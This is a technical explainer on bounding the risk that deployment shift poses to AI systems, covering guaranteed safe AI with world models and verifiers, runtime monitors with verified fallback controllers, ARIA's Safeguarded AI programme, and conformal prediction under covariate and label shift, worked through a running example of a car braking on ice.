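# Bounding deployment shift with runtime monitors, conformal guarantees and verified fallback controllers

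## What has to be bounded when an AI system leaves its test conditions?

Engineers prove or test an AI system's safety under particular conditions, such as a range of weather, a patient population or a type of traffic. Deployment shift is any difference between those conditions and the ones the system encounters in use. For example, a driving system may pass its trials on dry and wet roads and then encounter ice, but its trial results don't measure the risk on ice. Several lines of research aim to estimate such risks, or at least put an upper limit on them. Statisticians can bound a model's error rate using examples held back from training, and can correct the bound for some kinds of change in the data. Monitors raise an alarm when the assumptions behind a bound stop holding. Control engineers pair a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over after an alarm.

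Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles when deployed in the same operating domain. "Probably" is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and the usual 95% upper limit is about three failures per million miles. The larger worry is that the operating domain may not stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, and the estimate may then stop holding even if the car's software is unchanged. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that distributional shift (a change in the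 probability distribution of what the system encounters) will occur.

### A guarantee relative to a world model

The position paper "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a family of methods, called guaranteed safe AI, that combine an AI with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on a probability, that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

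In the formal version, a policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps a state of the world and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permissible set. For example, if ψ is the probability of a collision within an hour, the permissible set might run from 0 to one in ten million. The world model returns a set of distributions because modellers can often list what might happen next, such as a pedestrian's possible movements, without knowing how likely each possibility is. The verifier must then check every possibility on the list.

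A braking example shows what "relative to the world model" means. A car at speed v needs a braking distance of v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road. Suppose the world model assumes that μ is at least 0.4, roughly a wet road. The specification is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle, and the verifier proves that at 50 km/h the controller always keeps 25 metres of braking room. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs at most 24.6 metres under this model, so the proof succeeds. On ice, with μ near 0.1, the same car needs 98 metres. The proof is still correct for roads where μ is at least 0.4, but it doesn't guarantee that the car can stop in time on ice.

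Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model this well. They reply that any approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That argument concerns very capable systems, and it is little help when a deployed system's estimate of winter road friction is wrong. Their remaining reply, which is more useful here, is that a model can represent its own uncertainty and the guarantee can reflect it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier proves a policy safe for n steps relative to the model, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

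Even a small ε weakens the guarantee over many steps. At ten decisions a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so an ε of one in a million gives a guarantee of only about 96.5%. The formula also takes ε as given, and most of the difficulty is in finding a value that anyone could defend for real roads.

The more explicit a world model's assumptions are, the more of them can be checked later. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, where the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's implementation, up to models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law, and finally to specifications that must hold in all possible worlds. At level 0, a monitor has no stated assumption to compare with the incoming data. Because the designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time, Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model, or the relevant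 parts of it, be open to audit or monitoring while the system runs.

### Monitors and backups, as proposed and as funded

The paper applies this request to a sketch of an autonomous vehicle. The main driving system has to satisfy a full "rulebook" of ranked requirements in a specified set of scenarios, which include models of other road users, the weather and the time of day. Outside those scenarios, the vehicle has to maintain only a smaller core of safety requirements, which a backup system is responsible for. The backup has its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. During the drive, monitors check whether the main system's assumptions still hold and "predictively" trigger the backup if they do not.

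For the car on ice, the full rulebook might cover traffic law, comfort and arriving on time, while the backup only has to avoid hitting anything and come to rest at the roadside. The backup's world model might assume only that the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.1. A proof under that assumption covers dry roads, wet roads and most ice, but requires very cautious driving. The alarm must be predictive, because a car that first touches ice at 50 km/h with 25 metres of clear road cannot brake in time under any controller. A falling temperature or a slight slip on an empty stretch has to trigger the alarm while the car is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it safe.

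Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching the AI off is no substitute, since disabling the controller of a moving car is itself dangerous. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, then moving it to a safe mode unless a verifier clears it again. This keeps n small in the formula above. All of this is still a design, and the vehicle example includes no miss rate for the monitors and no failure rate for the backup.

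The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, planned to develop systems of this kind in a programme now funded with £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), version 1.1 of the programme's thesis, centred the plan on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would ensure an autonomous agent operates only within agreed limits. Two parts of the plan directly address deployment shift. Developers would train a backup policy to take over when safety verification of the high-performance policy failed. The backup would perform less well but carry stronger guarantees across a wider variety of situations. Monitors would also track the sensor readings and state estimates on which the safety certificate depended, to detect when the real environment diverged from the modelled one. The two mechanisms have different triggers because verification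 can fail even when the world model is accurate, and can succeed when the model is wrong.

Little of this went ahead as planned. The backup policy was part of a machine-learning area for which ARIA had set aside £18 million, but the agency cancelled that area before making the main award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities the money was meant to buy would probably arrive anyway. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA also dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, in which software acts on physical processes, and turned towards cybersecurity.

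Version 2.0 of the thesis, from May 2026, reflects both decisions. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and shifts the programme's aim to making society more resilient. Run-time monitoring remains as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer that compares observations with the mathematical model of the environment. Ammann also still lists, as one possible application, a main controller, runtime monitor and backup controller that engineers certify as a single system. The initial focus, however, is security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, for which ARIA now invites proposals. The programme changed because of the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so the change is not evidence that monitors and backups fail. But experimental evidence for the combined system now has to come mainly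 from other research.

### Kinds of shift and the distance between distributions

How far a guarantee can stretch depends on what has changed. Write P for the probability distribution of the data under the assumed conditions and Q for the distribution in deployment. Each data point has an input x, such as the car's sensor readings, and an outcome y. The joint probability factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

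In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so Q(x) differs from P(x), but the relation from input to outcome stays the same: Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Suppose a car's sensors can tell ice from other surfaces, and y records whether the car stops within its planned distance. A company tests the car where 1% of journeys involve ice and sells it where 10% do. On ice, the car is still as likely to stop within its planned distance as it was in testing.

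In label shift, the class frequencies change, so Q(y) differs from P(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so Q(x | y) = P(x | y). For example, a camera system that classifies road surfaces will meet more ice in January than in October, but the ice looks the same. Suppose 80% of icy roads and 10% of other roads look shiny to the camera. If 1% of roads are icy, a road that looks shiny has about a 7% chance of being icy. If 10% are icy, the chance is 47%. Label shift therefore changes the probability of ice given a picture, but the new frequency of ice is the only unknown needed to calculate that change.

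Concept shift is a change in the relation from input to outcome, with no such fixed structure to rely on. For example, if the fleet operator fits harder tyres, the car takes longer to stop at the same speed and surface reading. Concept shift also occurs when drivers learn to cut in front of autonomous cars. Sensor readings taken before the car brakes may look exactly as they did before the shift.

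Real shifts mix these types, and sometimes all that engineers can state is how far apart P and Q are. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test distribution P and the deployment distribution Q assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no possible outcome. This definition gives a bound on any failure rate. If A is the event that a car fails to stop in time, then Q(A) ≤ P(A) + d(P, Q), whatever kind of shift produced the distance.

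That generality makes the bound loose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car fails to stop in its planned distance once in 1,000 attempts on ordinary roads and once in 20 on ice. If the share of attempts on ice rises from 1% to 10%, the overall failure rate rises from 0.15% to 0.59%. If nothing else has changed, the total variation distance is 0.09, and the general bound on the new failure rate is 0.15% + 9%, or about 9.1%. This bound is valid but about fifteen times the actual rate, because it has to allow for the car failing on every one of the extra icy attempts. An engineer who knows that only the inputs have shifted, and by how much, can reweight the old test results and recover 0.59%. But the assumption that only the inputs have shifted may be false. If the car has also been fitted with harder tyres, for example, the reweighted figure is too low.

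### Envelope, residual and error budget

The operating envelope is the set of conditions for which engineers have established a guarantee. For the braking proof, it is every road with friction of at least 0.4, and for a statistical bound, it is the range of distributions Q that the bound covers. No envelope covers every condition, so engineers bound the probability of error inside the envelope and monitor for departures from it. When the system detects a departure, it hands control to a fallback that engineers have verified under weaker assumptions, and therefore within a larger envelope.

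The residual is the probability of harm that remains with the monitor and fallback in place. The monitor may fail to detect that the car has left the envelope, or detect it too late. The fallback may also take over in time but still fail because the road is worse than even its model allows for.

An error budget caps the total probability of harm over a stated period and divides that probability among the sources of harm. Other branches of engineering have long used such figures to judge their work. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after the theory improved. For the car, a regulator might allow one serious collision in ten million hours. The designers could assign half of that budget to errors inside the envelope, 30% to departures that the monitor misses or reports late,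 and 20% to failures of the fallback.

Each share then becomes a requirement on one component. If the car leaves its envelope once in 1,000 hours, and every missed departure ends in a collision, the monitor may miss no more than 3 departures in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would have to stage about 100,000 independent departures, and the monitor would have to detect every one. The result would hold only for departures that resemble the staged ones.

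## How does conformal prediction bound an error rate?

Designers who set aside part of an error budget for mistakes inside the operating envelope need an upper limit on how often those mistakes happen. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, provides one for almost any model. It turns a model's single forecast into a set of possible outcomes and limits how often the true outcome falls outside that set to a rate α, which the user chooses in advance. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, but it does require exchangeability, which deployment shift breaks. Exchangeability means that the order of the data points carries no information, so the new point is as likely as any other to have come last.

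### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses separate data to train and calibrate the model. The procedure below follows *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026). Suppose a model predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed and sensor readings, and engineers want an interval that misses the true distance at most one time in ten.

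1. Train the model on one part of the data and hold back n labelled examples for calibration, say 99 recorded stops.
2. Compute a nonconformity score s(x, y) for each held-back example. Here it is the absolute error of the prediction, in metres.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest error is 3 metres.
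4. For a new input x, output every outcome whose score is no larger than the threshold: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}. If the model predicts 20 metres, the interval runs from 17 to 23.

The proof that this works is a short argument about ranks. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new point with its true outcome. Training finished before calibration began, so if the data points are exchangeable, their scores are too. Assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal. Then Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. If it is below q, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller, and its rank is at most k. If it is above q, at least k calibration scores are smaller, and its rank is at least k + 1. The set therefore contains the true outcome exactly when the new score ranks among the k smallest:

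P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise coverage, the probability that the set contains the true outcome. Without ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is only slightly above the required 1 − α.

The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model makes large errors in calibration and ends up with wide intervals, but they still cover at the stated rate. The guarantee does require that engineers not use the calibration data for anything else first. Even using it to choose between two trained models, by keeping the one with the smaller calibration error, voids the guarantee, a case Angelopoulos and colleagues consider in an exercise in their textbook.

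Small values of α need many calibration points. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible outcome. To avoid this, n must be at least (1 − α)/α, which is 9 points for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01 and 9,999 for α = 0.0001. At this minimum, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so a single odd recording can determine it. The points must also be exchangeable with the ones the car will encounter. 9,999 consecutive camera frames from one drive would not meet this condition, because neighbouring frames resemble each other more than they resemble a frame from a new drive.

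### The threshold as an alarm

The same threshold can drive a monitor. The monitor has to act before the outcome is known, so it uses a score that depends on the input alone, such as the distance between a sensor reading and the nearest training example. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds q. By the rank argument, an input exchangeable with the calibration data sets off the alarm with probability at most α. Angelopoulos and colleagues express the same rule as a statistical test, with the p-value

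p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ Sₙ₊₁)/(n + 1).

The new score exceeds the threshold exactly when p ≤ α. This α limits how often the monitor raises a false alarm, but not how often it fails to detect ice that looks like ordinary road. At ten readings a second, α = 0.0001 still permits an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour.

To limit missed departures, engineers can calibrate on departures instead. They stage n departures from the operating envelope, score each one by how ordinary its sensor readings look, and use the scores to set a threshold for a target miss rate α. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever a reading looks no more ordinary than the threshold. If a new departure is exchangeable with the staged ones, the monitor misses it with probability at most α. Meeting this bound may cause constant false alarms if some of the staged departures look just like normal driving.

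The example budget for the car allowed 3 missed departures in 100,000. By the formula (1 − α)/α, a conformal bound at that level needs 33,333 staged departures, a third of the 100,000 needed to show with 95% confidence that the monitor meets the budget. It needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. Conformal coverage is marginal, meaning that it is an average over all the calibration samples the engineers might have drawn. With 33,333 departures and the threshold at the largest score, there is about a 37% chance that the monitor calibrated on their actual sample has a miss rate above 3 in 100,000. PAC guarantees, covered in a later section, keep that chance small.

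### What an average leaves out

A marginal guarantee also averages over inputs, so it can hold overall while failing for a particular group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25, provided that they are right often enough for older patients to compensate.

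Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can usefully guarantee 95% coverage for every patient given that patient's own age, history and symptoms. A method that guarantees such coverage for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except inputs that have a positive probability of their own. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. When inputs vary continuously, no calibration patient matches the new one exactly, so the data don't constrain the outcome at that exact point unless similar patients respond similarly, which is an assumption about the distribution.

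Their own theorem concerns a more modest aim, 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to run the ordinary method at 99.5% coverage. Even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, its error rate would be at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. The theorem shows that no method can give substantially shorter intervals than this kind of crude solution.

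Engineers can, however, calibrate each group separately if they define the groups in advance. Each group then needs its own (1 − α)/α calibration points, which is 9,999 at α = 0.0001. If 1% of journeys involve ice, collecting that many icy journeys takes about a million journeys in total, unless test drivers seek out ice.

### Losses that come in degrees

Coverage treats every miss alike, though a model that overlooks 2% of a tumour does less harm than one that overlooks half. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses of this kind. A parameter λ sets how cautious the system is, and Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i. The loss can never exceed B and never rises as λ grows. The method picks the smallest λ for which

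(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

B is the largest possible loss, used in place of the unknown loss on the new example. If the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new one is then at most α. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. In one test, the researchers used 1,000 images to calibrate a model that outlines gut polyps, aiming to overlook at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model overlooked an average of 9.87% of polyp pixels on the other 781 images.

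The guarantee requires that more caution never increases the loss. Without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. Driving can easily violate the condition, because braking earlier makes a car less likely to hit the vehicle in front but more likely to be hit from behind. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one data point barely changes the chosen setting. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses the same problem where λ controls which actions a policy takes.

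### How shift breaks the guarantee

The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues explains the failure with two groups, one with mostly small scores and one with mostly large ones. If the easy group is more common in calibration than in deployment, the threshold is too low. To use invented numbers for the car, let α be 1% and suppose 1% of the calibration journeys involve ice. Suppose also that the interval misses the true stopping distance on 0.5% of ordinary journeys and 50.5% of icy ones. The overall error rate is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50.5% = 1%, as guaranteed. In a region where 10% of journeys involve ice, the same interval misses 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 50.5% = 5.5% of the time.

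This is covariate shift. The interval was already wrong on half the icy journeys before the shift, but those journeys were too rare to push the average error rate above 1%. A coverage guarantee that held at every input would survive any covariate shift, but no useful method can give one without assumptions. Reweighting the calibration scores, covered in the next section, can bring the average error rate back to 1% if engineers know how much more common ice has become.

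Experiments show coverage losses of similar importance. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections with a 90% coverage target. Average coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test data and 82.2% after they created an artificial shift by resampling the test data to favour certain inputs. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) found a natural shift in two and a half years of Australian electricity records, where coverage was 85.2% against the same target. Coverage returned to 89.9% when they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable. In a separate experiment, they calibrated on American counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted changes in the Democratic vote in the rest of the country, with coverage of only 74.3%.

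### A bound on the lost coverage

The total variation bound from the first section, Q(A) ≤ P(A) + d(P, Q), also limits how much coverage a shift can cost. Suppose the calibration points come independently from P and the new point comes independently from Q. Once the engineers have calibrated, the threshold q is a fixed number, and "the new score exceeds q" is an event A. Averaged over possible calibration samples, P(A) is at most α. Therefore

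probability of a miss in deployment ≤ α + d(P, Q).

For the car, d(P, Q) is 0.09, and the bound is 10%, while the actual error rate is 5.5%. The bound is close enough to be useful only because α was already large. With α = 0.0001, a shift of just 0.01 raises the bound to 1.01%, about a hundred times α. Barber and colleagues caution that an additive loss can be far larger than a very small α. The bound also requires a value for d(P, Q), which *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls impractical to estimate without the densities of the two distributions.

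The event A depends only on the score, so we can tighten the bound by replacing d(P, Q) with the distance between the two distributions of scores, which is never larger. A change in scenery that doesn't affect the prediction errors then adds nothing to the bound. Comparing only the probabilities of exceeding a threshold can tighten it further. The largest difference between these probabilities, over all thresholds, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the total variation bound on lost coverage tends to 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1, while a bound based on Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances still allows an interval with 90% coverage.

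The derivation above assumed a single calibration distribution P, but data often drift while engineers are collecting them. The 2022 paper by Barber and colleagues covers this case too. The user gives each calibration point a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, typically higher for recent points, and takes a weighted quantile of the scores as the threshold. Let Z be the whole sequence of calibration points followed by the new point, and Zⁱ the same sequence with the new point and point i swapped. If R turns a sequence into its list of scores, then

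coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two points leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so no coverage is lost. If the data are independent, each distance in the sum is at most twice the total variation distance between point i and the new point. For a single P and Q, that factor of two makes the result weaker than the simple bound, but the result doesn't require the calibration points to share a distribution. On the electricity records, weights that shrank by 1% with each step into the past raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%.

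Such weights help little at very low error rates. Suppose the distribution drifts by at most ε in total variation per data point, and each weight is ρ times the next more recent one. The lost coverage is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99, the weighted data count as fewer than 99 full data points, and the threshold is infinite for any α below 0.01. An α of 0.0001 needs ρ above 0.9999, which raises the bound on lost coverage above 20,000ε. For that bound to add no more than another 0.0001 to the error rate, ε must be below 5 × 10⁻⁹.

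## How can the bound be kept when only the inputs or the class frequencies shift?

The total variation bound is loose because it allows for any kind of shift. If engineers know that only the inputs have shifted, and by how much, they can correct the conformal threshold and keep the original error rate α. A similar correction works when only the class frequencies have changed.

### Weighting the calibration scores

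Under covariate shift, an input x has importance weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), where Q(x) is its probability in deployment and P(x) is its probability in calibration. Suppose a company calibrates a car on 100 journeys, 10 of them icy, and sells it in a region where 55% of journeys are icy. If the journeys differ in no other way, an icy journey has weight 0.55/0.10 = 5.5 and any other journey has weight 0.45/0.90 = 0.5.

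Tibshirani and colleagues use these weights to move the threshold. In ordinary split conformal prediction, the n calibration scores and the unknown new score each carry the same share of the probability, 1/(n + 1). In the weighted version, calibration point i carries the share

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ)/(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

and the new input x carries w(x) divided by the same sum. Since nobody knows the new point's score yet, the method places its share at infinity. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − α. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing, so engineers only need to know the weights relative to one another.

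The proof resembles the rank argument for exchangeable data. Imagine that someone shuffles the n + 1 data points and asks which one came from deployment. The probability that it is point i is proportional to Q(xᵢ, yᵢ) times the product of P(xⱼ, yⱼ) over all the other points. This equals w(xᵢ) times the product of P over all n + 1 points, because under covariate shift the relation from input to outcome cancels:

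Q(x, y)/P(x, y) = Q(x)P(y | x)/(P(x)P(y | x)) = w(x).

The full product is the same whichever point came from deployment, so point i is the deployment point with probability w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues call such data weighted exchangeable. The new score is then a random draw from the n + 1 scores with the shares above, so it falls at or below their weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Placing the new point's share at infinity can't lower the threshold, so it can't reduce coverage.

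Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on the aircraft wing data, where the shift had cut coverage to 82.2% against a 90% target. The data set has 1,503 noise measurements with five inputs, such as sound frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they trained a linear model on a quarter of the data and calibrated it on another quarter. They resampled the test data in proportion to a known function of two of the inputs, which gave them the true weights. With those weights, average coverage rose to 90.8%.

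Coverage also varied more from trial to trial than it had without the shift. When a few points carry most of the weight, the threshold depends mainly on those few. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size,

(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ))²/(w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²).

For the car, the effective sample size is 100²/(90 × 0.25 + 10 × 30.25), or about 31, so the 100 weighted journeys give a threshold about as stable as 31 unweighted ones. This rule of thumb worked well on the wing data. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with the calibration set cut to the effective sample size, the spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method.

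Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, use the same weights to produce a full probability distribution for the outcome. A car could use this distribution to calculate its chance of needing more than 25 metres to stop. Their simulations support the method's validity, which they conjecture but do not prove.

### When the prediction set contains everything

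Suppose the car meets an icy road and α is 0.05. The calibration weights add up to 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 5.5 = 100, so the new point's share of the total weight is 5.5/105.5, or 0.052. The 100 calibration scores have the remaining 0.948, which is less than the required 0.95, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible stopping distance.

Although such a set is useless as a prediction, the car can treat it as a signal to hand control to the fallback. The car can compute it before braking, because the new point's share depends only on the input. In this example, the set contains everything whenever w(x) exceeds 100 × 0.05/0.95, or 5.26. The signal means that the calibration data are too sparse to support the required error rate at this input, though the input may still be safe. With 200 calibration journeys in the same proportions, the new point's share on the same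 icy road would be 2.7%, so the car would get a finite interval.

The set is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least w(x)(1 − α)/α. The weights average about 1, so roughly that many calibration points are needed. In the earlier example, where the share of icy journeys rose from 1% to 10%, an icy journey has weight 10. At α = 0.0001, the car would need about 100,000 calibration journeys, around 1,000 of them icy, rather than the million needed to calibrate icy journeys separately. Weighting needs fewer journeys because it guarantees only the average error rate over the new mix, and the error rate on ice alone could still reach 0.1%.

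The average also includes the journeys on which the set contains every possible outcome, which always count as covered. In the region where 55% of journeys are icy, the guarantee allows misses on 5% of all journeys, and every one of them could fall on the other 45%. The error rate while the primary controller is acting could then be as high as 11%. The 5% is the right figure for an error budget that counts harm per journey, but the designers must add the fallback's own failures on the journeys it handles, which are more than half of the total.

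### Errors in the weights

Engineers usually have to estimate the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, that input's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). This requires a sample of deployment inputs but none of their outcomes. On the wing data, weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave 91.0% average coverage, though the random forests sometimes produced much longer intervals. The test was favourable because there were only five inputs and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

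With estimated weights ŵ, the exact guarantee no longer holds. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) proves that coverage is still at least

1 − α − Δ, where Δ is half the average of |ŵ(X) − w(X)| over calibration inputs.

The result assumes that engineers estimate the weights on data separate from the calibration set. If ŵ also averages 1 over the calibration distribution, Δ is the total variation distance between the true deployment distribution and the one the estimated weights imply. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) states its bound in this form.

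Suppose the company believes that 40% of journeys in the new region are icy, when the true share is 55%. Its estimated weights are 4 for ice and 0.67 for other roads. Δ is then ½(0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.167) = 0.15, which equals the error in the estimated share. With α at 5%, the bound on the error rate is 20%. Without reweighting, the total variation bound would be 50%, since the calibration and deployment distributions are 0.45 apart. The 20% figure is a worst case, in which the interval misses on every icy journey that the company failed to expect.

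At the error rates that safety budgets require, Δ can easily dominate the bound. If α is 0.0001, an error of 0.0001 in the share of icy journeys doubles the bound. Estimating a share near 55% with a standard error that small takes about 25 million independent journeys. Weights that depend on a whole camera image are even harder to estimate than weights that depend on one frequency. The engineers can avoid some of this work if they know what caused the shift. If only the frequency of each road surface has changed, and journeys on a given surface look the same as before, the weights depend only on the surface, and weather and road records may be enough to estimate them. The next section covers high-confidence bounds that allow for uncertainty in the weights.

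A good model offers some protection when the weights are poor. The 2020 paper on treatment effects uses a model that predicts a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome for each input, and a nonconformity score that measures how far the outcome falls outside them. If the predicted quantiles are accurate everywhere, the interval has the right coverage at every input, and the weights hardly matter. Coverage approaches the target as the data grow if either the weights or the quantiles become accurate. This theorem only describes the limit, so it doesn't give a figure for a budget at a given sample size.

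Deployment may also include inputs that never occur in calibration. The true weight of such an input is infinite, so its prediction set contains everything and the guarantee still holds. An estimated weight may be finite, which hides the lack of calibration data. In the wing experiment, the random forests sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a point came from the shifted data, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probabilities at 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. With equal sample sizes, this cap limits the weight to 99. Among 10,000 calibration points, a new input of weight 99 has about 1% of the total weight, so at α = 0.05 it gets a finite interval even if no calibration point resembles it. If 2% of deployment inputs lie in regions absent from calibration, they alone add 0.02 to Δ.

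### Abstaining where the data don't overlap

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) addresses both extreme weights and unseen regions. It uses kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights without first estimating either distribution. The weights are chosen so that a large family of smooth functions have nearly the same averages over the weighted calibration inputs as over the deployment inputs. The remaining mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Each weight must stay between 0 and a cap, which the researchers set at 30, so no single point can dominate.

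Their bound on the coverage error has one part that grows with the MMD and another that shrinks with the effective sample size (ESS). With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration outcomes, coverage differs from the target by at most

B · MMD + 2ε + (5 + √(½ log(1/δ)))/√ESS.

Here B and ε describe how well smooth functions can represent the relation between inputs and scores. The bound explains the trade-off well but is numerically loose. With δ = 0.05 and an effective sample size of 31, the last term alone is about 1.1, which is uninformative. Reducing it to 0.01 takes an effective sample size of about 390,000. B and ε are also unknown in practice, because they depend on how the outcomes relate to the inputs.

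A selective version abstains on deployment inputs that the calibration data represent poorly. It chooses a selection value between 0 and 1 for each deployment input together with the calibration weights, subject to keeping a minimum fraction of the inputs. It then drops the inputs with low values and recomputes the weights for the rest. The coverage claim applies only to the inputs it keeps.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested both versions on five data sets of drug-like molecules, for tasks such as predicting toxicity. They used the 15% of molecules least like the average one as the test set and set the selective version to keep half of them. The table shows how far coverage was from the target, in percentage points, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%. CoDrug is an earlier method that estimates the two input densities separately.

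| Data set | No weights | CoDrug | Logistic regression | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 14.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Averaged over the data sets, the selective version's deviation was 55% lower than CoDrug's. The deviation of kernel mean matching without selection was only about 19% lower, so most of the gain came with abstention. The selective version makes no prediction for half of the test molecules, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. On HIV, weights from logistic regression did worse than no weights. On BBB-Martins, which covers whether molecules cross from the blood into the brain, the selective version still missed its target by 21 points. One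 possible reason is that the methods computed their weights from 64 numbers in the network's last hidden layer, and the relation between those numbers and the outcome can change even if the relation between the molecule and the outcome doesn't.

The method has further limits as a safety monitor. It selects from a batch of deployment inputs, but a car has to decide about one input at a time. The user also sets the fraction to keep in advance, so if that fraction is half and only a tenth of the inputs are well supported, the method will keep some poorly supported ones. The algorithm also leaves out the share of the weight that Tibshirani and colleagues place at infinity, so it gives no automatic warning when the data are too sparse.

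### When class frequencies change

Under label shift, the weights depend on the class rather than the input: w(y) = Q(y)/P(y). Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients were ill when it calibrated a classifier, and 30% are ill during an outbreak. An ill patient then has weight 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a healthy one has weight 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

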